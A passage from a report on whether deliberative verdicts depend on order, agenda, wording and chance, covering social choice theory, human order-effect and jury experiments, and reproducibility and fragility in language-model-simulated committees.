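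No ordering of the careers along a line gives all three selves who produced the cycle single-peaked preferences. If teaching is in the middle, A's and B's preferences are single-peaked, but C's aren't, because C ranks the middle option last. If another career is in the middle, the same problem arises for a different self.

Deliberation might bring people's preferences closer to a single line without making them agree. List, Luskin and colleagues tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2012) using Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens give their opinions before and after learning about an issue and discussing it. They measured closeness to single-peakedness by the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a common line. By this measure, the three selves score two thirds. Preferences came closer to single-peakedness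 after deliberation, and not only because people agreed more about which option was best. The increases were larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

The last finding suggests that deliberation itself had some effect, although people who deliberate well may differ from others in ways that also matter. Ingham (2013) is more sceptical and sees neither a good theoretical reason nor solid evidence for the effect. Even if the effect is real, further discussion might reverse it. People who have argued only about cost can line up along a scale from cheap to expensive, but if more discussion persuades some of them that fairness matters too, the options would differ in two ways and a cycle would again be possible.

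Rules can also hold a result in place. Miller describes Kenneth Shepsle's 1979 idea that institutions create stability where majority preferences alone would not. For example, the budget committee could decide one kind of spending at a time. The members want to add 0, 10 and 0 million to hospitals, and 0, 0 and 10 million to schools. The median is 0 in both cases, so the committee makes no change, which is exactly what Ann wants. Nobody can overturn this by proposing a change to only one kind of spending, although Ben and Cara would both prefer to add 3 million each to hospitals and schools.

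The same committee could first decide how much to add in total and then how to divide it. The members want totals of 0, 10 million and 10 million, so the median is 10 million. For the difference between hospital and school spending, they want 0, 10 million more for hospitals and 10 million more for schools, so the median is an even split. Hospitals and schools now each get 5 million more. Both ways of dividing the question seem reasonable and both produce a stable result, but Ann gets everything she wants under only one of them.

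Requiring a larger majority makes more options stable and can make the starting point decisive. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) gives an example with four voters and five options, where any change requires three votes. Four of the options form a cycle, each beating the next by three to one, while the fifth ties with all of them. A group that starts with the fifth option will therefore stay there, while a group that starts with any other option will never reach it. Two runs of a deliberation under this rule, with the same participants and preferences, could differ permanently because the designer chose a different default.

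### Linked yes-or-no questions

Deliberators also have to answer questions that are logically connected. Suppose three of them vote on whether chimpanzees have a sense of their own future, whether it is wrong to cage chimpanzees if they have one, and whether it is wrong to cage chimpanzees.

| Deliberator | Chimpanzees have a sense of their future | If they do, caging them is wrong | Caging them is wrong |
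|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each deliberator's are consistent. Suppose earlier decisions bind later ones. If the group takes the questions from left to right, it accepts the first two claims and must then conclude that caging chimpanzees is wrong. If it begins with the last question, it decides that caging them is not wrong and must then reject whichever of the other two claims it considers last.

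List (2004), in *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions*, proved that the order of such decisions matters if and only if the decision-maker's initial dispositions violate certain standards of rationality. He distinguishes two degrees of path dependence. In the stronger kind, one order leads to accepting a claim and another to rejecting it, which requires an inconsistency like the majority's. The weaker kind arises when someone's dispositions are consistent but don't include everything that follows from them. For instance, she might accept the first two claims about chimpanzees without noticing what they imply. If asked about cages first, she gives no verdict, but if she considers the other two claims first, she concludes that caging chimpanzees is wrong.

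An individual whose views are consistent and who draws every conclusion that follows from them will reach the same result whatever order she considers the questions in. But a group can violate these standards even if each of its members satisfies them, as the table shows. List proved that, under some conditions, groups can't avoid path dependence, and that this lets people influence the result by setting the agenda or voting strategically. So making each participant a better reasoner doesn't solve the problem.

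*Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses the model to explain why one person can answer differently when the same choice is worded differently. The person who thinks it wrong to push a man off a bridge, but is drawn to the principle of minimising deaths, will approve of the push if a question leads her to accept the principle first. If the question leads her to think about the push first, she will have to reject the principle. Reflective equilibrium should make this less likely, because it lets her revise her earlier decision.

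### Riker's conclusion and idealized voters

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker argued that results like these make it meaningless to treat a majority decision as the will of the people. Reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences. Because people can also manipulate agendas and vote strategically, an observer often can't tell from a result what voters want. Riker thought elections were still valuable because they let voters remove bad officials.

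Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in 1986 that a possible series of votes from one option to another need not be likely, because what happens depends on the institutions in which people vote. They also pointed out that votes can be useful evidence about which option is right even if they are sometimes wrong. This helps someone who treats the verdicts of idealized deliberation as evidence. If Susan's possible careers have a correct ranking, at least one of the three majorities in the cycle must be mistaken, but the other two may still be right. A constitutive theorist who makes the majority's verdict the standard can't say that any of them is mistaken.

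In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie argued that real cycles are rare and that Riker's historical examples of them don't stand up to examination. Ingham thinks Mackie greatly overstates the case. Mackie's reply is also less useful for an AI that simulates deliberation, because there is no historical record of how idealized people vote.

The theorems of Plott and McKelvey apply to idealized voters if they vote by majority on options that differ in several ways. The theorems already assume that voters have consistent preferences, and being well informed wouldn't arrange the voters' favourite points in the pairs that Plott's theorem requires for a stable result. It might even make it easier for the chair to steer the vote, because fully informed voters could support improvements so small that ordinary voters may overlook them. But fully informed voters could also foresee where the agenda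 was leading and reject a series of steps that would leave everyone worse off.

These theorems hold preferences fixed and change the order of the votes, whereas a persuasive essay changes the preferences themselves, so they don't show that the order in which Susan reads essays would affect her verdict. They also don't apply to a single deliberator who has one consistent ranking. And the all-powerful chair has to know how everyone will vote, which a designer who fixes the agenda before the deliberation starts usually won't. The agenda may still decide the result without the designer intending it.

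A designer can also check whether the order of voting matters. After the deliberation, each participant can rank all the options, and a program can work out the majority vote between every pair. With ten options there are only 45 pairs. If one option beats all the others, it will win a series of two-way votes in any order, as long as people vote for what they prefer. If several options form a cycle, the designer can report the cycle instead of a winner that depends on the order of voting.

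## What happens when people judge the same case again

Having Susan deliberate twice wouldn't show whether a different order of essays would change what she wants, because she would remember the first time. Psychologists and sociologists get around this problem by dividing many people into groups at random, changing one detail for some of the groups, and comparing the results. They can also change nothing and see how much groups that started out alike come to differ.

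### The order of moral cases

Much of the evidence on order comes from two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway vehicle is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push one person into its path. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such pairs of cases to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied which case came first. The table shows how many people in each group judged the two actions morally equivalent.

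| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order matters because opinions about Push are firmer than opinions about Switch. People who have just condemned pushing someone tend to rate Switch lower to match, while people who have just approved of Switch are less willing to rate Push higher. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found effects of similar size with other pairs of cases, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl.

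Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested whether philosophers do better when they know the cases well or take more time. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each rated Switch and either Push or a variant of it called Drop, where a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

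| Case | Average rating when shown first | Average rating when shown second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.62 means that someone who saw Switch second would rate it worse than someone who saw it first about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if order had no effect. The change in order also moved the average rating from the good side of neutral to the bad side.

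Among people who saw Push, 24 percent rated it the same as Switch when Switch came first, and 45 percent did when Switch came second. The two groups were alike on average, so the order must have determined whether at least a fifth of these people rated the cases the same. The true share could be higher, because the order may have had the opposite effect on some people, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

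Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of each case. They then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The median time spent on the first case doubled, from 49 to 98 seconds. Reflection changed people's judgments, since 39 percent of this group rated the cases the same, compared with 54 percent of the others. But it didn't detectably reduce the effect of order, although the study was large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting even a small reduction.

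Expertise didn't reduce the effect of order either. Philosophers who said they already knew the trolley problem, had expertise on it or held a stable opinion about it were no less affected than other philosophers. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26 percent rated the cases the same when Switch came first and 56 percent did when it came second. Among all other philosophers, the shares were 42 and 52 percent. The larger difference among ethicists may be due to chance, because there were only 99 of them and Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons.

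The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. One would save a fixed number of people, and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the outcomes were described in terms of deaths, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 percent when they were described in terms of lives saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. Everyone then saw a second, very similar disaster described the other way, and their choices were closer to an even split under both descriptions. So the first description still influenced the second answer, presumably because people wanted to be consistent.

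These experiments probably overstate how much order would affect a finished deliberation. Participants rated each case as it came, and nobody asked them for a final verdict on both. Someone who approved of Switch and then saw Push may have wanted to change the first answer, as reflective equilibrium would allow.

The closest thing to a final verdict was a question at the end about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, but only 46 percent did after seeing Push first. The 2015 study showed no sign of this effect, with 59 percent endorsing the doctrine when Switch came first and 62 percent when it came second. The results may not conflict, because only 66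 philosophers took the 2015 study under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a useful comparison.

The principles philosophers endorsed did depend on another detail that shouldn't have mattered, which was whether they had seen Drop or Push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them whether harming one person face to face in order to help several is better or worse than doing so in a less personal way. Of those who had seen Drop, 32 percent called the personal way better, compared with 22 percent of those who had seen Push. So the choice of examples can influence which principles people accept, even if the evidence about the order of examples is mixed.

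It is well established that order affects how people judge cases. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* cites six publications reporting order effects on moral intuitions, the earliest from 1996, and several studies have found that people judge Switch more harshly after Push. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later work has confirmed that philosophers are susceptible too. But all these participants read a few short paragraphs and answered within minutes. Susan would read whole books and could return to the early ones after finishing later ones. That might weaken the effect of order, or the first book might shape how she understood all the others.

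### Separate worlds with the same start

Order can also matter when people see what others have already chosen. A song may be popular because it is good or because a few early listeners happened to like it, and we can't tell which from its actual history, since it happened only once. To create several histories, Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), set up a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", each starting with zero downloads, and also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song.

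In this report's terms, the eight worlds are eight runs of one specification. To measure how much results differed between worlds, Salganik and colleagues took each song's share of downloads in every world and averaged the difference over all 28 pairs of worlds. For instance, if a song had 1, 3 and 8 percent of the downloads in three worlds, the pairs would differ by 2, 5 and 7 percentage points, or 4.7 on average.

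Eight groups of people would differ somewhat even if nobody knew what anyone else had chosen, because their members have different tastes, so different results alone wouldn't prove path dependence. To measure how much groups differ without influence, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the visitors who had seen no download counts into two halves and compared them, repeating this a thousand times. The eight worlds differed from each other by more than these halves did. Since the songs, the starting counts and the kind of people were the same everywhere, the extra difference must have come from early downloads influencing later ones.

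In a second experiment, the page listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The worlds diverged further, so the layout changed how much luck mattered. The songs that people liked best when choosing independently still rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used the same method with political opinions, which may tell us more about values than musical taste does. They asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies. Participants in eight of the ten worlds could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, while those in the other two could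 not.

Seeing this information more than doubled the gap between the parties, and which party took which side was largely a matter of luck. In two worlds, for example, Democrats favoured a statement about genetic information and Republicans opposed it, while in two others their positions were reversed. Across all pairs of the eight worlds, the party more likely to agree with a statement changed 49 percent of the time, about as often as it would by chance.

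The first ten people to answer were a better guide to the division between the parties than the parties' deeper values, though someone who saw only one of these worlds would probably have explained the division by those values. The gap between the parties among those ten had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The later gap was less correlated with the opinions of people who answered independently, although the article gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

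Macy and colleagues designed the experiment to give early opinions a strong influence. They chose statements on which people had few settled views, coloured them red or blue to match the party in the lead, and asked for each person's opinion "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican". But these choices led to different results in different worlds only because early answers varied by chance.

A second version, with 2,310 participants, suggests that attention to the content of an issue weakens the influence of early answers. Before giving their own opinion, participants chose an explanation for their party's position and then predicted, for a chance of winning $100, which party would be more likely to agree. This time, the outcome correlated more strongly with independent opinions (0.69) than with the answers of the first ten people (0.42). Macy and colleagues had expected the prize to make people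 follow the crowd more closely. They think the extra tasks instead drew attention to what each statement said. That explanation is encouraging for idealized deliberation, which asks people to think about reasons, but they arrived at it after seeing the result.

### Whether early luck lasts

An early lead could shape a verdict permanently, or it could fade with longer deliberation. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt 2019) reanalysed the music experiments by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. In the first experiment, the average correlation between songs' ranks in a world and their ranks among independent listeners rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.78 in the later half. It would have been about 0.79 in the later half if nobody had seen download counts. In the second experiment, where the page listed popular songs first,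 the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 if nobody had seen the counts. The worlds were becoming more alike, and the experiments may have stopped too early to show how alike they would become.

Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment with seven choices between two options, including artworks, songs and imaginary election candidates. In each pair, he gave the option that fewer people chose independently a false head start of about 93 percent of the displayed votes. The first hundred participants split roughly evenly. As the count became less lopsided, later participants found it easier to follow their own preference, and the independently more popular option eventually won in all seven cases.

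The less popular option did win twice in another version, where participants could choose only from what two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. Some had no choice because both predecessors had picked the same option. An early lead can last if it prevents people from considering the alternative. A deliberation might have the same problem if participants could read only the arguments that earlier participants had recommended.

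Van de Rijt's results seem hard to reconcile with those of Macy and colleagues, who found no sign that their worlds were becoming more alike. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, explain the difference by what happens when an option moves just ahead of its rival. Suppose that 45 percent of people choose A and 55 percent choose B when the two are level. The difference in appeal, d, is 10 points. Let M be the jump in A's support when it goes from slightly behind to slightly ahead. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that A can keep a lead permanently whenever

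M > d.

If M is 30 points, 60 percent of people choose A when it is ahead and 30 percent when it is behind, so a lead for either option tends to grow. If people choose one after another and look only at which option is ahead, A ends up with a lasting majority in about 32 percent of worlds. (From a tie, A takes the lead with probability 0.45 and then keeps it forever with probability 1/3. For B, the probabilities are 0.55 and 4/7, so A's share of the lasting leads is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.314).) If M is only 6 points, at most 48 percent choose A when it is ahead, so A always loses its lead eventually.

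Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the condition on van de Rijt's experiment, the political experiment by Macy and colleagues, and a third experiment with trivia questions. The option with less independent support finished ahead in at least one world for 27 of the 28 questions where M was larger than d, but for only 5 of the 29 where it wasn't. Some of these leads might have disappeared in longer experiments, since each trivia world had at most 100 participants.

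Part of the difference between the experiments is what they showed participants. Van de Rijt showed exact numbers, so every vote for the trailing option made the next one slightly easier. Macy and colleagues deliberately showed only which party was ahead, so a vote for the trailing party usually changed nothing that the next person saw. Someone who designs a deliberation has to decide whether participants see an exact count, only the current leader or nothing, and this choice can determine whether a lead gained by early luck lasts.

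When the effect of luck does fade in these experiments, the outcome returns to what most people would have chosen independently. This stability is useful, but the outcome is not necessarily right.

### Juries that hear the same case

Mock jurors argue with each other, unlike people in the music and political experiments, who only saw each other's choices. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed many mock juries the same filmed re-enactment of a murder trial. In most laboratory studies of this kind, at least some juries return a verdict different from the most common one.

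The best-known predictor of a jury's verdict is its first ballot, which depends partly on who happened to be on the jury. To calculate how much difference this could make, suppose each juror is drawn at random from a population in which a certain share would vote to convict after seeing the trial.

| Share of the population who would convict | First-ballot majority to convict | Six against six | First-ballot majority to acquit |
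|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 18% | 16% |
| 80% | 98% | 2% | Less than 1% |

If every jury with a majority followed it, two such juries would agree about 69 percent of the time in the first case and almost always in the second. So the choice of jurors matters most when the population is closely divided. Even in the first case, a majority of a 100-person panel would vote to convict about 97 percent of the time. A larger panel therefore reduces the effect of who is on it, although 100 people can't hold the same kind of conversation as a jury.

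A minority of real juries acquit even though most of their jurors favored conviction on the first ballot. Research on mock juries suggests that jurors who argue for acquittal persuade their colleagues more easily than those who argue for conviction. Because this bias affects all juries, it doesn't necessarily make their verdicts more varied, and it could make them more alike if it settled most close cases the same way.

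Awards of money vary more than a choice between two verdicts can. Punitive damages are payments that a court orders to punish a defendant, on top of compensation for the victim. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) contrasts people's moral reactions, on which they largely agree, with the erratic sums they award in punitive damages. The researchers used judgments from 899 people eligible for jury service to estimate what different kinds of juries would decide, such as all-female or all-male juries. People may agree less on dollars than on outrage because the dollar scale has no upper limit. Two jurors who are equally angry at a company might award $100,000 and $10 million.

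Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, tested whether discussion evens out these differences by forming more than 500 mock juries from over 3,000 people, about six per jury. If each jury had awarded the average of six independent opinions, the standard deviation of the awards would have fallen to 1/√6, or about 41 percent, of the figure for individuals.

The juries' awards were no more predictable than those of individuals. Discussion made large awards much larger and small awards smaller, which cancelled the smoothing that averaging would have produced. Part of this change may have widened the gap between serious and minor cases, which would not by itself make juries disagree about the same case.

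Juries also tended to award more than the median of what their members had favoured beforehand. Schkade and colleagues attribute this to arguments for higher awards being more persuasive than arguments for lower ones. Suppose six jurors would individually award 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 million dollars. Their median is 2.5 million, but if the juror at 20 million is persuasive, the jury might settle on 8 million. Another jury with the same median, whose most severe member favoured 5 million, might settle on 3 million.

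The form of the question therefore matters for idealized deliberation. Asking Susan's idealized selves to rate medicine from 0 to 10 would limit how far apart their answers could be, while asking how much money she should give up to stay in medicine would not. Neither format is obviously correct, but the second would probably make the procedure look much less reliable.

Mock jurors aren't judging a real defendant and usually deliberate for hours at most, so their verdicts may be less careful than those of real juries. Real trials can't easily show whether this matters, because each defendant normally has only one jury.

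### Citizens' panels and longer deliberation

Citizens' panels come closer to idealized deliberation, since their members may study a question for several days and hear from experts. Giving the same question to several separate panels would show how much their conclusions depend on who takes part. But panels are expensive, so organisers have little reason to pay for a second one just to see whether it agrees with the first.

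Even unanimous agreement among a few panels would be weak evidence that a procedure reliably returns the same verdict. If it returns verdict A with probability p, the chance that n independent panels all return A is pⁿ, so unanimous agreement rules out, at the 5 percent level, only values of p below 0.05^(1/n).

| Panels that all return A | Lowest value of p still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
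| 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Four panels can all return A even if the procedure returns A less than half the time. Showing that it returns A at least 95 percent of the time would take 59 panels, which at $200,000 each would cost nearly $12 million. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because two careful panels that reach opposite conclusions are enough to show that the procedure doesn't always give the same answer.

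Deliberative Polls offer an easier comparison, because participants discuss the same issue in many small groups. But the groups also meet together to question the same experts, so if they ended up agreeing, the shared sessions might be the reason.

Participants in the music and political experiments knew nothing about the other worlds, but an idealized deliberator could learn what happened in other runs. Suppose Susan learned that copies of her who read the essays in the opposite order had reached the opposite verdict. She might reread the essays, look for the point where the copies diverged, and become less confident in her own conclusion. Macy and colleagues hope for a similar effect in politics, where people who knew their party might easily have taken the other side could become more tolerant of those who disagree.

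General knowledge of order effects may not be enough to prevent them. In the 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, a third of the philosophers said they already knew about experiments on how philosophers respond to trolley problems, yet the researchers found no level of familiarity or expertise that protected people from the effect of order. Knowing that order influences people in general is different from seeing the verdict you would have reached in a different order, which no experiment with people can show you, because someone who has read the cases in one order can't read them fresh in another.

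## Reruns and small wording changes in deliberation simulated with language models

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless someone includes the earlier text, so it can read the same cases fresh any number of times. A researcher can give a simulated Susan the essays in one order, then return her to the same starting point and give her the opposite order. The researcher can also repeat a run unchanged, or change only the wording of the question, and see whether the verdict stays the same.

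### Why identical requests can produce different text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, but the same request still often produces different text. Anthropic warns in *Method*, a reference page for programmers, that results at this setting "will not be fully deterministic".

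The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Because of rounding, a sum can depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why that order varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server splits up long sums. Batch size depends on traffic, so the text one person receives can depend on how many other people are using the service.

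The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two responses picked at random would match less than 8 percent of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", both of which are true.

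People who run a model on their own hardware can remove this variation. When the lab rewrote the relevant programs to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The rewritten programs were slower. A separate test that had taken 26 seconds took 42, even with a faster version of them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this method. Fixing the seed isn't enough, because a seed controls the random choice of tokens at higher temperatures but not the arithmetic behind the probabilities (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

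Storing numbers with more digits also makes results more consistent. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always picking the most probable token. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy didn't vary.

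Runs diverged where two tokens were nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.8 percent and "have" 43.9 percent on one combination, but "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point on another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise found that these numerical differences matter for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly at all for those near 0 or 1.

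Someone who uses a company's online service can control very little of this. The company may also change the model, and Cohere's guide to using seeds, *predictable outputs*, says that an update can stop an old seed from reproducing its text. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), even the same open model can perform differently when different companies host it.

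### Committees that repeat exactly but still diverge

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) tested whether removing all this noise makes a simulated deliberation stable. They used committees of five agents, each run by a language model, that discuss a policy question for 20 rounds. In every round, each agent receives the scenario, a table of the committee's current views and up to 15 earlier arguments. It then writes an argument and states how strongly it favours each of three options. After the last round, the committee makes a decision. The 12 scenarios cover immigration, health, income, climate, speech and the governance of AI, with two on each.

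In their most controlled test, Shimao and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on a single chip and always picked the most probable token. With this setup, repeating a discussion reproduced all 20 rounds exactly. They prepared 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rephrasings written by an AI and nine versions that changed only the formatting. They checked by hand that the numbers, options and constraints stayed the same.

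The discussions still diverged, and the committee often reached a different decision. In one health scenario, formatting changes alone made the discussions diverge.

Shimao and colleagues define a decision's fragility as the share of the 20 versions that don't lead to the most common decision. A fragility of 0.60 means that 8 of the 20 versions lead to it. That is close to the maximum of 0.65, because with three options the most common decision must occur in at least 7 of the 20 versions. At a fragility of 0.60, two versions picked at random would agree about a third of the time, roughly as often as if the committee had drawn lots.

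Most researchers who simulate groups with language models couldn't notice a problem like this, because nearly all such studies report a single run, according to a review cited in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025). Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues ran their own simulated online forum 30 times.

Wording also affected some individual judgments without any discussion, and discussion tended to make the effect larger. Shimao and colleagues had the same committees judge each version once, with every agent answering independently. Decisions were often less fragile than after 20 rounds of discussion, especially in some of the most fragile scenarios, but not in every setting.

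### Measuring how fast discussions separate

To see how quickly discussions diverge, Shimao and colleagues average the five agents' preferences in each round. Suppose one committee gives the three options weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The distance between the committees is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0²), or about 0.14, on a scale that ends at about 1.41. For R runs, the average distance in round t is

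D(t) = [2 / (R(R − 1))] · Σ ‖p̄ᵢ(t) − p̄ⱼ(t)‖,

where p̄ᵢ(t) is the average preference in run i and the sum covers every pair of runs. Twenty runs make 190 pairs. The divergence index, λ̂, is the slope of the straight line that best fits the logarithm of D(t) from round 3 to round 20. An index of λ̂ means that the distance grows by a factor of about e^(17λ̂) over those 17 rounds.

The values in the table come from a second series of experiments, run on companies' online services at temperature 0. Shimao and colleagues kept the wording the same and repeated the discussion of one health scenario about 20 times for each kind of committee.

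| Committee | Index per round | Growth over 17 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| Five copies of one model, with roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Five different models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Five different models, with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

The distance would take 31 rounds to double at the lowest value, longer than the whole discussion, and about seven at the highest. Giving the agents roles, such as speaking for welfare or for rights, raised the index for copies of one model but lowered it for a mixed committee. The chair's role, drawing the discussion together, seems to matter most. Removing the chair's instructions lowered the estimated index in all five scenarios where Shimao and colleagues tried it, most clearly in two.

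The index can be positive even when small differences aren't being amplified. Two committees that took independent random steps, like the walkers in Forethought's comparison, would also drift apart, with an index of about 0.05 over rounds 3 to 20. Three of the four values in the table are near or below that. An online service can introduce new rounding differences in every round, so accumulated noise might explain those three. Only the mixed committee without roles clearly separated faster. The comparison is rough, because a committee's preferences can't keep moving once they reach the end of the scale.

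Shimao and colleagues accept that the index doesn't prove chaos in the mathematical sense, and that these reruns are weaker evidence of amplification than their tests on a single chip, where no fresh noise enters. But every agent receives the scenario again in every round, so a changed wording affects the whole discussion, not only its start. Some wordings might push the committee steadily in one direction, which would make the discussions diverge even if no small differences were amplified.

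The experiments on memory give better evidence that the agents amplify differences by reacting to each other. Agents normally see the last fifteen arguments, which cover three rounds of a five-agent discussion. When they could see only three, the index fell in all four scenarios tested. It also fell in both scenarios where Shimao and colleagues reduced the number to one. Some divergence remained, however.

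Shortening memory is an awkward way to make idealized deliberation more consistent, because such deliberation is supposed to consider more than people normally can. An advisor who forgets most of what she has heard may be more consistent only because fewer arguments can affect her.

### How one word can redirect a discussion

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, used the same small model to simulate a discussion of how a country should pay for universal health coverage. While an agent was writing, they altered the numbers inside the model during one step, made no further changes, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed.

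The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (12 percent) where two tokens were nearly tied, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one token was far ahead. An eighth of the trials in each group were controls with no alteration. The largest alterations were as big as the model's internal state, but the contrast remains without the two largest sizes, with changes in 142 of 3,840 trials at near-ties and in none of the 1,920 others.

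Pushing the model's state towards the second-ranked token changed the text 43 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent when it was pushed the other way. Near-ties were also much more sensitive than clear choices in five other policy scenarios and in an even smaller model.

A changed word affects the decision only if later speakers respond to it differently. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued 15 discussions after a near-tie between possible next words had gone the other way. The text stayed different in all 15, but the committee's preferences or decision changed in only 4, including 3 that ended with a different final decision.

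These figures don't mean that one changed word has a 20 percent chance of reversing a decision. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai selected the 15 cases, and even the same result from a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. Their alterations were deliberate and may not resemble ordinary rounding errors. The experiment also didn't compare committees with a single agent writing at similar length, so it doesn't show that committees are especially vulnerable.

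A trivial difference can affect the verdict even when one option is well ahead, because it can change which of two almost equally likely words an agent writes. Whether the agent begins a sentence with "cost" or with "fairness", for example, could decide what the committee discusses next.

### Newer models in games and voting advice

Most of the committee results come from small or old models, although the mixed committees included Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better models might be less swayed by formatting, but greater size alone may not make them so. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models were not necessarily more stable. Nobody seems to have published a similar committee test of the strongest current models, but researchers have tested some newer models on simpler tasks.

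In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five recent models play a game about a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 units in total, everyone may lose whatever they have left. In the games rerun at temperature 0 or with new wording, all six players were copies of the same model. The players saw each other's contributions but couldn't talk.

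Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the variation only a little, from an average of 6.6 different sequences of moves per set of ten games to 5.5. The average contributions barely changed. The table shows how much each player contributed over a whole game, averaged over games with a 10 percent and a 90 percent risk of loss. It leaves out Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose players averaged 20 units under all five conditions.

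| Model | Original prompt | Rerun | Temperature 0 | First rewording | Second rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 35.1 | 31.8 | 20.6 |

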